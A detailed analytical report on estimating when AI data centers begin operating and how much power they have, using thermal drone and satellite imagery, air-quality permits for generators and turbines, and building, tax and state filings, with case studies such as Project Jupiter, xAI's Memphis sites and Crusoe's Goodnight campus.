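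SynMax checked the site again on 3 June and reported no heat from either building in *Still Cold* (2026). On 25 June, parts of the first building's cooling were warm and about 25 of the site's 62 generators were running, according to SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* (2026). Journalists then flew their own thermal drone for Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* and found at least 45 generators running.

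Analysts who relied on satellite images of the cooling equipment reached a different conclusion:

| Date | Evidence | Finding for the first building |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Satellite images, Knuhtsen and colleagues | About 25 MW running |
| 9 March 2026 | Thermal drone, SynMax | Cooling installed but cold |
| 15 April 2026 | Satellite image, Epoch AI | About 30 chillers installed; 50 MW counted as operational |
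| 3 June 2026 | Thermal drone, SynMax | No heat |
| 25 June 2026 | Thermal drone, SynMax | Cooling partly warm |

Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* lists the site as operational with 50 MW of IT power. The notes in Globaia's copy date the opening to "early 2026", based on the installed chillers, a disclosure by the builder DataOne, and the estimate by Knuhtsen and colleagues. None of this is direct evidence that the building was drawing power.

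SynMax's account is more convincing. Bare metal can look colder to a thermal camera than it is, but the same cooling units looked warm on 25 June, so their material can't explain the earlier readings. A lack of power is also a plausible reason for the delay. Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland* describes a finished building with an air permit still pending, on-site generation not yet operating, and about 5 MW from the grid, which could run a few servers but not a 50 MW building.

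Still, SynMax sells these flights, and no independent survey confirms the cold readings. Floodlight's footage shows only that the generators were running later. A cold reading also applies only to the moment of the flight, so the building could have run briefly between flights.

If it didn't, the first building started between 3 and 25 June. The midpoint, 14 June, is eight months after the reported start and two months after Epoch AI began counting the full 50 MW. The standard deviation is about six days. Even then, only parts of the cooling system were warm, so the building may not have been running at full capacity.

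Reported dates can also be too late. The data company IIR Energy listed a 100 MW building in Muskogee, Oklahoma, with a start date of 31 July 2026. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* (2026) reports warm to hot heat exchangers across the whole block on 15 July. The building may have started well before then, since SynMax's satellite-based indicator had suggested it could be running in May. Flights cost SynMax's clients $1,000 each, and a few around the expected opening would give a much better start date than a single flight.

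### Thermal satellites

Satellites can make similar measurements without anyone visiting the site. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026 (SatVu, 2026) and began selling its images on 29 June. SatNews (2026) gives the satellite's resolution as 3.5 metres by day and night. At that resolution, a 5.5-metre fan is less than two pixels wide, too small to study individually, but a row of cooling units or a substation covers many pixels.

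SatVu advertises up to 20 observations a day from a planned fleet of 10 or more satellites, which it hopes to have in two to three years. SatNews gives no revisit interval for HotSat-2 alone, but dividing 20 by 10 suggests at most two observations a day, and probably fewer over most places.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises to detect when data centers go live. Thick cloud blocks the infrared light that the satellite detects, so SatVu's claim that its monitoring works "regardless of weather" is too strong. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* explains that metal roofs can look dark because they emit little infrared, and sunshine can warm a roof whether or not anything inside is running. Comparing night images of the same building from before and after the suspected opening would avoid much of the confusion caused by roof material and sunshine.

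SatVu's public example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) says the image distinguishes active from dormant parts of the site by the heat of rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu didn't name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms' 700 MW facility is in Rockdale.

The image is good evidence that a satellite can see which parts of a very large site are warm, but it doesn't test whether a satellite can detect when a site opens. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* says the image came from HotSat-1, whose camera failed in December 2023. SatVu released it two years later, so it doesn't demonstrate near-real-time monitoring. The release doesn't compare the warm areas with the mine's power records or give an error rate for such readings.

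### Why heat doesn't yet give megawatts

No published method for converting thermal images to a data center's megawatts appears to have a known margin of error. SatVu's release gives no power estimate, and SynMax uses its drone surveys to decide whether a building is running.

The difficulty is that a thermal camera measures surface temperature, while the heat leaving an air-cooled building depends on how much air its fans move:

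Heat removed = mass of air per second × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

Warming a kilogram of air by 1°C takes about 1,000 joules, so removing 1 MW of heat with air that warms by 10°C requires about 100 kilograms of air a second. If the fans move half as much air, the same temperature rise means they are removing 0.5 MW. An analyst who doesn't know the fan speed can't tell from the temperature rise which figure is right.

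Evaporative towers are harder still to judge from thermal images, because much of the heat leaves as water vapour and the air may warm very little. Someone with metered power data for a few sites could calibrate thermal images against that data and publish the error, at least for one type of cooling.

### The 150-day rule

Most buildings have no thermal survey, and many have no sharp image from around the time they opened. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, it waits for evidence of both.

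If a roof is finished on 1 March, the default opening date is 29 July. That date doesn't change if the chillers are ready in May, but if they aren't ready until 10 October, the opening moves to 10 October or later.

In Epoch AI's Omaha example, Google's second building opened on 19 November 2024, about eight months after its roof was finished, because its cooling towers were not completed until shortly before then. The default estimate would have put the opening in mid-August.

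In practice, Epoch AI varies the delay by site and often counts from a different event. Its *Meta Gallatin*, for example, relies on a lack of construction activity and the time since the structure was completed.

| Building | Counted from | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha 1 | Finished roof | 6 months |
| Google Omaha 2 | Finished roof | 8 months |
| Meta Gallatin | Completed structure | About 6 months |
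| Meta Sarpy | Shell, cooling and electrical equipment that look complete | 90 days |
| Meta Huntsville 1 | Colour on a few fans | 30 days |
| Meta Huntsville 2 | Final phase of construction | 120 days |

The rule accounts for delays visible from above, such as missing chillers, but not for late chips or a problem inside the building. Installed equipment may also lack the power to run, as apparently happened at Vineland. These hidden delays make the estimated dates too early.

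If the true average delay is 200 days, buildings dated by the default will appear to open 50 days early on average, and adding more buildings won't cancel the error. For a total that doubles every ten months, this error makes the estimate on any given day about 12% too high. Forecasts of the next doubling would also be 50 days too early.

### One building, a whole campus and the actual load

A campus can be called "operational" long before most of it is running. Epoch AI judged from an image taken on 26 September 2025 that the first two buildings at Abilene were probably fully operational. Six months later, they were still the only two running.

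xAI's second Memphis site had even more left to build when it opened. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 239 MW of IT power in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June, with 1,531 MW projected for February 2027. When the first computers came online, the site had 16% of its projected capacity. Epoch AI therefore records the first operational date separately from the date a campus reaches one gigawatt. Companies' own dates are harder to compare, because some call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the first group of computers is online.

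Signs that a building is running don't show how much power it is using. If a 100 MW building switches on a fifth of its racks, its fans may spin and its exhaust may be warm, but its computers will draw at most about 20 MW. A tracker that counts the building's full capacity will still add 100 MW to its total.

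## Air-quality permits: reading power capacity from generators and turbines

A data center needs an air-quality permit because its backup generators, and at some sites its gas turbines, pollute the air. The company has to tell the regulator how many machines it plans to install and the power rating of each, so an analyst can add up the ratings to estimate the site's power capacity, sometimes before construction begins.

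The total generating capacity in a permit application can differ greatly from the power the site will use. The application may include spare machines, alternatives that the company won't buy, and generators for buildings it won't start for years. Backup generators may cover only part of the site.

### What an application contains and how to find it

New Mexico's application form has a row for each machine, with its make, model, rated capacity and pollution controls. In applications, Epoch AI also finds blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name. The regulator then sets limits on emissions, fuel or running hours.

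One permit may cover several buildings. Virginia DEQ (2023), the state's environmental regulator, issued Amazon a single permit for emergency generators at four neighbouring addresses in Aldie.

Many regulators publish these documents online. New Mexico posts the application, the draft permit and the regulator's analysis, grouped by county. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, the source list for a public tracker, includes Virginia's state permits, the registers of California's regional air districts, and the facility registry of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

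Searching by company name often fails because the applicant may be a little-known affiliate. *Primary documents*, an unsigned online compilation, reports that the permit for xAI's turbines in Memphis names CTC Property LLC. At Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico that will run computers for OpenAI, the applicant was first Acoma LLC and later Yucca Growth Infrastructure LLC. Both listed the same suite in Austin, Texas, as their address, so searching for it would have linked them.

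The location in a permit notice can be wrong. New Mexico Environment Department's *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2026) gives one of Project Jupiter's power plants a latitude of 31.3233 degrees, which would put it in Mexico, but also says it is 4.1 miles from Santa Teresa, New Mexico. The intended latitude was probably 31.8233, about 55 kilometres further north.

Companies can also keep parts of an application secret. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center complained that large portions of the Project Jupiter applications were redacted, according to *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access to Project Jupiter* (Buffalo's Fire, 2025).

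The application date is a better guide to when a company made its plans than the permit date, because approval times vary so much. Virginia DEQ took 170 days to approve Amazon's Aldie permit and 479 days to approve one for a Vantage data center in Sterling.

### From diesel generators to IT power

Owners often install enough backup generators to run the whole site at peak power. Suppose a data center has five halls, and its permit lists ten generators for each, with engines of 4,000 horsepower. The estimate takes four steps:

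1. Convert horsepower to electrical power. An engine of 4,000 horsepower produces 2.98 MW of mechanical power. If the generator turns 95% of that into electricity, it supplies 2.83 MW.
2. Multiply by the number of generators: 50 × 2.83 = 142 MW.
3. Remove the spares. If each hall has two, then 40 generators can carry the full load, and facility power is 40 × 2.83 = 113 MW.
4. Divide by the peak PUE, because the generators also run the cooling. At a peak PUE of 1.4, IT power is 81 MW.

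Treating the result of the second step as IT power would give an estimate 75% too high. The first step is easy to miss because applicants enter the engine's horsepower on New Mexico's form, not the generator's kilowatts. Reading 4,000 horsepower as 4,000 kilowatts would make the final estimate 41% too high.

Most data centers have one or two more generators than they need at full load, according to Trinity Consultants' *Virginia Department of Environmental Quality Releases Three Air Permitting Guidance Documents*. These spares are harder to correct for because a permit may not show whether they serve one hall or the whole site. In the example, subtracting two spares for each hall leaves 113 MW, while subtracting two for the whole site leaves 48 generators, or 136 MW.

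In Virginia, the type of engine may show which generators are spares. Trinity explains that the regulator expects the generators needed at full load to meet the strict Tier IV emission standard or have equipment that removes nitrogen oxides. The regulator expects the spares to be dirtier Tier II machines, for emergencies only. A permit for 40 Tier IV generators and ten Tier II generators without that equipment would therefore suggest ten spares.

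This doesn't work for older sites. In early 2023, Virginia DEQ estimated that data centers in Loudoun County had about 4,021 Tier II generators and only 130 Tier IV ones. It may not work for future sites either, because Trinity Consultants' *Virginia DEQ Initiate the Process to Revise Presumptive BACT* describes a proposal to require the same pollution controls on emergency and non-emergency generators.

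If the generators can back up only part of the load, the estimate will be too low. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut. If the 113 MW in the example covered only half the load, facility power would be 227 MW. An analyst needs other evidence, such as a count of the cooling units, to detect partial backup.

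When a company builds a site in phases, the permit may cover all of them or only one. A permit from Virginia DEQ for the Gainesville Crossing campus names five companies, one for each phase, so the generators it covers could belong to buildings built years apart. A new permit may also replace an old one. Virginia DEQ issued a permit in October 2023 that superseded one from November 2022 for the same site. Adding the generators from both permits would count the same ones twice.

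### Project Jupiter's turbines

In November 2025, Project Jupiter's developers applied to build two gas-fired power plants, East and West, to supply the campus. The equipment table that Acoma, LLC (2025) submitted for East lists nine turbines: seven Siemens SGT6-5000F and two of the larger SGT6-9000HL. According to a footnote, Acoma would build only six or seven of these, depending on which it could buy. It would use either seven of the smaller model, or four of the smaller and two of the larger.

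The table also gives two capacities for each model. The advertised capacity is the maximum output at sea level. The requested capacity is the output at the site, where thinner air reduces a turbine's power. The smaller model has an advertised capacity of 260 MW and a requested capacity of 244.5 MW. For the larger model, the figures are 440 MW and 340.8 MW.

| Turbines counted at East | Advertised capacity (MW) | Capacity at the site (MW) |
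|---|---|---|
| All nine | 2,700 | 2,393 |
| Seven smaller | 1,820 | 1,712 |
| Four smaller and two larger | 1,920 | 1,660 |

The two real options differ by only 3% in capacity at the site. Counting all nine turbines at their advertised capacity gives 58% more than the larger option. The table also has two rows for emissions during startup and maintenance, which repeat the capacity of one turbine of each model. Software that added up the whole column would get 3,400 MW, about twice the plant's actual size.

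For West, the regulator's notice lists 34 GE turbines of 32.9 MW and 20 Mitsubishi turbines of 27.9 MW. These are probably alternatives too, because Acoma, LLC's *West Microgrid Ozone MERPs* calculates emissions for two configurations. The 20 Mitsubishi turbines alone would supply half as much power as the 34 GE turbines, so the second configuration may combine both models.

The Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use* supports this reading. It reports 41 turbines and about 2.8 GW for the two plants together, which matches seven Siemens turbines and 34 GE turbines with a combined capacity of 2,830 MW at the site. Someone who read only the public notices, which don't mention the alternatives, would count 63 turbines and 4,070 MW.

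The remaining corrections reduce the estimate further:

| Correction | Result (MW) |
|---|---|
| All turbines in the notices | 4,070 |
| Only one option at each plant | 2,830 |
| One spare turbine at each plant | 2,553 |
| Divided by a peak PUE of 1.4, to give IT power | 1,823 |
| Divided among four equal data centers | 456 |

Removing the alternatives is well supported, but the number of spares and the peak PUE are assumptions. Dividing by four depends on how the developers planned the phases. In September 2025, the developers told the county that the first phase would have 700 to 900 MW of generation. Stephen Fischmann, a former state utility regulator, told the Albuquerque Journal that Acoma seemed to be seeking enough power for all four planned data centers, at about 700 MW each. A quarter of 2,830 MW is 708 MW, which fits both statements. An analyst who attributed all the capacity in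 the application to the first phase would overestimate that phase by a factor of four.

### Emission caps and the 250-ton threshold

In the United States, a large new source of air pollution needs a stricter permit under a federal programme called Prevention of Significant Deterioration. The threshold for Project Jupiter's gas plants was 250 US tons (227 metric tons) of any one regulated pollutant a year. The first pollutant to reach the threshold is often nitrogen oxides, which engines produce when they burn fuel and which contribute to smog. New Mexico's regulator has 180 days to decide on a stricter permit, compared with 90 days for a smaller source.

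Regulators classify a plant by its potential to emit, which is normally calculated as if every machine ran at full power all year. A company can lower that figure by accepting a binding cap on emissions, fuel or running hours. A plant that stays under the major-source threshold this way is called a "synthetic minor" source.

Without a cap on running hours, backup generators would cross the threshold. A large Tier II engine may emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the 50 engines in the earlier example could emit about a ton an hour and reach 250 tons in ten days of continuous running. With a limit of 50 hours a year, they would emit at most about 53 tons annually.

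Project Jupiter's applicants asked for caps just under the threshold:

| Plant | Potential nitrogen oxides (tons a year) | Cap requested in November 2025 | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 521 | 248.90 | 245.0 |
| West | 388 | 249.97 | 245.0 |

The regulator refused both requests in December. New Mexico Environment Department's *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2025) calls the cap for East "not practically enforceable" because it was only 1.1 tons below the threshold. The *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2025) gives the same reason for West, where the margin was 0.03 tons. Acoma could propose lower caps or apply for the stricter permits. It lowered both caps to 245.0 tons. New Mexico Environment Department's *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* then classed East as a minor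 source, and the notice for West did the same.

Splitting the project in two also kept it below the threshold, because a single plant with the two original caps combined would have been allowed 499 tons. Colin Cox, an attorney at the Center for Biological Diversity, told the Albuquerque Journal that the split avoided regulation. The regulator had agreed to treat the plants as separate sources because their parcels didn't touch, although both plants would power the same campus. The developer said the data center buildings had to be close together, and the remaining land left the plants about 1.25 miles apart.

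East has only 60% of the two plants' combined capacity, so an analyst who finds one permit should check for others nearby before estimating a site's power.

### Why tons of pollution don't give megawatts

An annual emission cap limits the energy a plant can generate in a year, but not its peak power. If East could meet its 245-ton cap only by running less, it would generate 47% of its maximum yearly output. It could still run at full power on any given day, and it could generate more over the year by emitting less per megawatt-hour.

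Emissions per megawatt also differ greatly between technologies. In 2026 Project Jupiter's developers replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it. The table compares both plans with the 15 gas turbines that xAI received permission to run in Memphis:

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Potential nitrogen oxides (tons a year) | Tons per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
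| Memphis gas turbines | 248 | 87 | 0.35 |
| Project Jupiter East gas turbines | 1,712 | 521 | 0.30 |
| Project Jupiter fuel cells | 2,462 | 37 | 0.015 |

The fuel cells would have about ten times the capacity of the Memphis turbines and emit less than half the nitrogen oxides. An analyst who estimated power from emissions without knowing the technology could be wrong by a factor of 20.

Carbon dioxide is a better check because it depends mainly on how much fuel the plant burns. David Baake, an environmental attorney, told the Albuquerque Journal that the two gas plants would emit 12.7 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year. A gas turbine of this kind emits about 0.5 metric tons per megawatt-hour, so the plants would generate about 25 million megawatt-hours a year, equivalent to 2,900 MW running all year. That is within 3% of the 2,830 MW from the turbine count. Both figures probably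 come from the same applications, so their agreement confirms that the turbine list was read correctly, but it doesn't show that the developers would build that much.

### From gas turbines to fuel cells

News From The States reports that the gas plants drew more than 7,000 public comments and that the regulator postponed its decision from 22 April to 21 July 2026. The developers withdrew the applications in April and proposed the fuel cells instead. Oracle (2026), which supports the project, says the change reduces nitrogen oxides by about 92%. A tracker that had recorded 2.8 GW of gas turbines would have counted machines that the developers never installed.

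The New Mexico Environment Department's *New Source Review Permit* (2026), a draft from July, allows up to 2,275 "clusters" of fuel cells with a total capacity of 2,462 MW. Each cluster contains several units rated at 260 or 325 kilowatts, so multiplying the number of clusters by the rating of one unit understates the capacity. Even at 325 kilowatts, the result is only 739 MW, less than a third of the stated total. The draft also labels the plant a "major" source under a separate federal programme for operating permits, which usually has a threshold of 100 tons.

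The draft limits output to 21,567,164 megawatt-hours a year. That averages 2,462 MW over the year's 8,760 hours, so the limit would let the plant run at full capacity all the time. It therefore doesn't indicate how much power the campus expects to use.

The fuel limit provides a check on the output limit. The plant may use up to 136,782 million cubic feet of natural gas a year. At a typical 1,040 BTU per cubic foot, that gas contains about 41.7 million megawatt-hours of heat. The fuel cells would have to turn 52% of it into electricity to reach the output limit, which is plausible. An analyst can use the same calculation to estimate average power when a permit gives a fuel limit but doesn't state megawatts.

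Under the draft, the fuel cells must provide all the backup power as well as the normal supply, so the 2,462 MW includes any spare capacity. Oracle says the fuel cells replace the diesel generators in the earlier plan, so estimating this site's power by counting diesel generators would give zero.

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court rejected two challenges to Project Jupiter and allowed permitting to resume (KSFR, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*, 2026). In November, the state and the developers asked to delay the public hearing on the permit. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reports that the buildings already constructed still had no power. The missing permit is good evidence that the buildings were not about to open, even though finished buildings with cooling equipment could look ready in satellite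 images.

### The Memphis turbines

At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, photographs and permits gave very different numbers of gas turbines:

| Date | Evidence | Turbines | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Photographs from an aeroplane | 35 | 421 |
| 2 July 2025 | County permit | 15 | 248 |
| 19 October 2025 | Satellite image | 12 | 198 |
| 13 May 2026 | Satellite image | 12 | 198 |

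The 421 MW figure comes from De Chant (2025), *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*. The other capacities use the 16.5 MW per turbine given in Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, which also provides the May 2026 count. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports that imaging showed 24 turbines on the site, so the number was already falling when the permit arrived.

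An analyst who relied on the permit would have underestimated the capacity of the 35 turbines photographed in the spring by 41% and overestimated the capacity of those on the site in October by 25%.

*Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that none of xAI's turbines had a permit until July 2025, and that the company first applied six months after it started running them. *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2025) also says that xAI installed all 35 turbines without a permit. The Federation of American Scientists says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but this is probably a mistake.

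The main dispute is whether the temporary turbines needed a permit. They ran under a claimed 364-day exemption. The county health department's lawyer said the EPA had advised that temporary turbines didn't need permits, while the Southern Environmental Law Center argued that running them was illegal. The county's air pollution board upheld the permit for the 15 permanent turbines by six votes to one on 15 December 2025, according to the Tri-State Defender. The law center's lawyers, who represented the permit's opponents, called the decision "a dismissal without consideration of the law on the merits".

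A month later, the EPA published a final rule that, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, reaffirmed that such turbines need a permit before they run. Mississippi's regulators still exempt turbines on trailers at Southaven, just across the state line, where xAI generates power for its second data center. Floodlight's thermal drone images showed more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running there. Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution* dates the footage to nearly two weeks after the EPA's rule. Earthjustice and other groups sued in April 2026, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, asked for an emergency injunction in May.

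Southaven's turbine numbers are even easier to misread than those in Memphis. In March 2026, Mississippi permitted 41 permanent turbines with about 1.2 GW of capacity. In mid-May, Cleanview counted 59 turbines in satellite images and estimated their capacity at 1.3 GW. All 59 were temporary, and none of the permitted turbines had arrived yet, so the similar totals do not confirm each other.

The reported number of temporary turbines varies with the date as well as the source. The groups that sued in April believed there were 33, and the state later confirmed 46. Cleanview reports that xAI added 19 turbines between March and May, so new arrivals probably explain part of the difference.

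An exact turbine count doesn't give a site's total power if the site also has a grid connection. Cleanview believes that Colossus in Memphis can draw 300 MW from the grid, and adds the turbines' output to get about 500 MW. But the Greater Memphis Chamber describes the 15 permitted turbines as emergency backup. If they are, facility power is about 300 MW, and the 12 turbines on the site could supply only two thirds of it. The Federation of American Scientists gives 300 MW as the site's published expected capacity, which supports the lower figure.

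### Counting data centers from generator permits

Analysts can also use generator records to estimate the power capacity of a whole county. Virginia DEQ's figures for Loudoun County add up to about 4,150 diesel generators at data centers in early 2023. The regulator made the estimate while considering a temporary variance for generators during grid emergencies.

Converting that count to demand involves several rough assumptions:

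1. Data center generators commonly supply 2 to 3 MW each, so 4,150 of them would supply 8.3 to 12.5 GW.
2. If one in five is a spare, the rest would supply 6.6 to 10 GW.
3. At Epoch AI's 60–80% of capacity, average demand would be 4 to 8 GW.

The high end of this estimate is twice the low end, and the estimate could still be too high because Epoch AI's percentages are for AI data centers. A half-empty cloud data center would use a smaller share of its capacity. Using the generator ratings in individual permits would remove much of the uncertainty in the first step, and site plans would help with the second.

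UnGovr's tracker is more detailed, combining Virginia's generator inventories and California's generator registrations with other public records. It also uses Epoch AI's database as a baseline for capacity, so its figures aren't an independent check on Epoch AI's. Any count based on permits will miss machines that regulators exempt, including all the turbines Cleanview counted at Southaven.

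## Building permits and other public filings: dating plans and estimating final size

Air permits cover only equipment that pollutes. Companies also file documents about a data center's land, buildings, water, taxes and grid connection, and these can show how many buildings a company plans before crews have cleared any land. Without such documents, analysts have to guess, as at Google's Omaha site, where Epoch AI expects a fourth and fifth building because the cleared land has room for them.

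How well a filing can date construction depends on whether it records an intention, an authorisation or a completed event. The names and rules vary by state and county, but the usual pattern in the United States is:

| Filing | What it records | When it usually appears | What it can date or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-abatement agreement | Intention, often with deadlines | Often before clearing, sometimes after | Number of buildings, total power, latest planned completion |
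| Grid connection request | Intention | Years before the site needs power | Most power the company might want |
| Signed grid connection agreement | Authorisation | After the grid operator's studies | Power the grid will supply, and from when |
| Site plan approval | Authorisation | Before most building work | Layout, floor area, number of buildings |
| Stormwater notice | Intention to disturb land | Shortly before clearing | Approximate start, area of disturbed land |
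| Grading permit | Authorisation | Before earthwork | Earliest legal start of earthwork |
| Building permit | Authorisation | Before foundations or steel | Floor area; inspection log dates finished stages |
| State construction registration | Intention | Before or after work starts | Floor area, planned completion |
| Water permit | Authorisation | Before the building opens | Upper limit on evaporative cooling |
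| Occupancy certificate | Completed event | After the final inspection | Latest date by which the building was ready for use |

A building permit's inspection log can be more useful than the permit itself. If an inspector passed the foundations on 10 March, they were in place by then, whatever the planned schedule. An occupancy certificate is good evidence that a building was ready for use, but it doesn't show whether any chips had been installed.

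Water permits can help estimate a site's evaporative cooling capacity. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so removing 1 MW of heat for a day takes about 36 cubic metres of water. A permit for 3,600 cubic metres a day would support at most about 100 MW of evaporative cooling, and somewhat less in practice because operators flush out some water to remove salts. This method doesn't work for sites that don't evaporate water.

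Tax-abatement agreements, in which a county gives up some tax revenue in return for investment, are especially useful in Texas because counties there have little power to regulate development and use these agreements to set conditions. RFD-TV's *Texas County Uses Tax Incentives to Steer Data Center Development* reports that Floyd County would require air-cooled systems at a proposed Amazon campus. An analyst would then know which cooling formula to use.

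Tax agreements don't always come before construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the developer Cloudburst broke ground near San Marcos, Texas, in November 2025. The county approved its tax agreement on 21 April 2026, according to the San Marcos Daily Record's *Guadalupe Co. passes Cloudburst Data Center development, tax agreements*. Still, companies have a reason to sign before the computers arrive. An agreement in Haskell County, Texas, for example, gives no tax relief on equipment already on site when the agreement took effect.

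### Goodnight's filings in date order

Crusoe, a data center developer, is building a campus for Google near Claude, in the Texas Panhandle. Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* reports that Crusoe submitted tax-abatement documents to Armstrong County in August 2024. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* dates the first land clearing to 19 May 2025, nine months later. Cleanview also gives May as the start, and *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* attributes that date to local news, so the two May dates seem to come from different evidence. Data Center Map's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* says Crusoe broke ground in June.

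The state's records give a later start date. Texas requires builders to register large projects so that a specialist can check the plans for disabled access. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for Building 1 lists a registration date of 21 August 2025 and a start date of 25 August, 98 days after clearing began. The start date might refer only to work on the building, since crews have to prepare the site first.

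The later buildings are a better test because Epoch AI's notes on an image from 23 December 2025 describe work on each of them. The table compares that image with the state's records for Buildings 3, 5 and 6, and with copies of the July 2026 records in Zabalist's *Llano Building 3* and *Llano Building 4 in Claude, TX*.

| Building | Registered | Stated start | Visible on 23 December 2025 | Stated start late by at least |
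|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, first registration | 14 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 | Foundations | No conflict |
| 3, second registration | 23 July 2026 | 25 May 2026 | Foundations | 153 days |
| 4 | 24 July 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Foundations | 174 days |
| 5 | 26 January 2026 | 15 April 2026 | Outline | 113 days |
| 6 | 26 January 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Outline | 143 days |

A satellite image that Cleanview ordered on 24 February 2026 shows Buildings 5 and 6 under construction, 50 and 80 days before their stated start dates. This is stronger evidence than an outline, which could mean only that crews had levelled the ground.

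The department warns on its page for Building 2 that submitting false or misleading information breaks state rules. But it reviews projects for disabled access, so it has little reason to check when digging began. Goodnight is not the only Panhandle data center registered late. The owner of another, code-named Project Pumpkin 2A, registered it two days after its stated start date.

Anyone who takes these records at face value can mistake old work for new. The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Plans $1B Texas AI Data Center Expansion, Pursues Nuclear Power* (2026) describes the July registrations as plans to "add" two buildings and says construction of Building 3 began on 25 May. The foundations of both buildings had already been visible for seven months when the article appeared.

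The completion dates in the filings were too optimistic. The filing for Building 1's interior gives 12 September 2026. Epoch AI judged from the state of the building in April that Crusoe would miss that date, and forecast an opening on 15 December. The filed date for Building 2's interior is about two months after Building 1's, so Epoch AI added two months to its Building 1 forecast. This seems reasonable, because a delay that affects both buildings may not change the gap between them. According to Data Center Map, updates at a community open house in September 2026 put the first handover to Google in early 2027, more than three months after the filed completion date.

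### Estimating Goodnight's final size

The state register has at least nine entries for Goodnight's six buildings. Buildings 1 and 2 each have one entry for the shell and another for the interior, and Building 3 appears twice. Adding up the floor area in all nine gives 5.97 million square feet. Counting each building once gives 4.19 million (about 389,000 square metres), which matches Data Center Map's total. Counting the duplicates would overestimate the floor area by 42%.

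New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* reports that the original tax documents described a plan for 1,030 MW in two phases, with up to 530 MW for the first four buildings and 500 MW for three more. Crusoe has since cut the number of buildings from seven to six but made the last four much larger.

Epoch AI projects 1,006 MW of IT power for the finished campus, while the original plan's 1,030 MW probably includes cooling and other equipment. The Energy Mag reports that the first phase would have four buildings, each with four 25 MW data halls, or 400 MW in total. Dividing the first phase's 530 MW by 400 MW gives 1.33, close to Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4. At the first phase's ratio, the original 1,030 MW would support about 777 MW of IT power, so Epoch AI's projection is 29% larger than the original plan, despite the missing building.

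Scaling by floor area gives a result between the two. Epoch AI assigns 103 MW of IT power to each of the first two buildings. The other four each have 66% more floor area, so at the same power density they would have 171 MW each, for a campus total of 890 MW. Epoch AI's total implies 200 MW for each of those four, which requires about 17% more power per square metre. That is plausible for newer chips, but the true campus total could easily be 100 MW lower than Epoch AI's.

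New Project Media says the amended tax filings omitted further information about the plans. But Epoch AI cites updated blueprints on page 46 of the amended agreement, so the attachments are worth reading.

The power supply could also delay part of the campus. Cleanview says that Buildings 5 and 6 will run on gas turbines with no grid connection, and that Crusoe applied for an air permit for the turbines in January 2026. *Crusoe*, in the trade directory Baxtel, says that Texas paused state permits for data center projects, including this one, in September. If that's right, about 400 MW of the projected IT power could be late even if the buildings are finished on time.

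### Hidden names, missing documents and unused permits

Neither Crusoe nor Google appears in any Goodnight registration that lists an owner. The owner is "GN DC1 LLC" in some and "GN DC1, LLC" in others. Zabalist's list of the company's other projects leaves out Buildings 5 and 6, probably because its software treats the two spellings as different companies. The street also appears as both "Lima Rd" and "Lima Road", so a search for "10001 Lima" is less likely to miss registrations than a search for the full address.

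Another public register may identify a company that the permit does not name. The Texas Comptroller publishes a list of data centers with a state tax exemption, including the owner, occupant and operator of each. Many owners are companies set up for a single site, such as "1000 Bolton Rd Owner, LLC". But for a site owned by an affiliate of Aligned Data Centers, the list gives the AI cloud company Lambda as the operator.

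Some documents stay private. The Elgin Courier's *Subsidies entice $4B data center* reports that Bastrop County, Texas, approved a tax agreement for an EdgeConneX data center without releasing the specifics. Online access also varies by place. The tracker UnGovr uses property records from Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties in Virginia and is still adding others. Epoch AI notes that it can't see as far into a site's future without regulatory documents. A tracker may therefore show more planned capacity in one county than another only because the first county publishes more.

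A company can also change its plans after officials approve them. An incentive plan from Muskogee County (2025), in Oklahoma, describes data centers of about 300,000 square feet each but says their number and size are "subject to change". Multiplying that floor area by a guessed number of phases would give only a rough estimate of the final size.

Other permits go unused because companies drop projects, sometimes after work has begun. ENR's *Microsoft hits pause button on $1B in data centers in Ohio* reports that a contractor had started clearing land in New Albany before Microsoft dropped its plans there and at two other sites. A satellite image could have dated that clearing correctly even though no data center followed.

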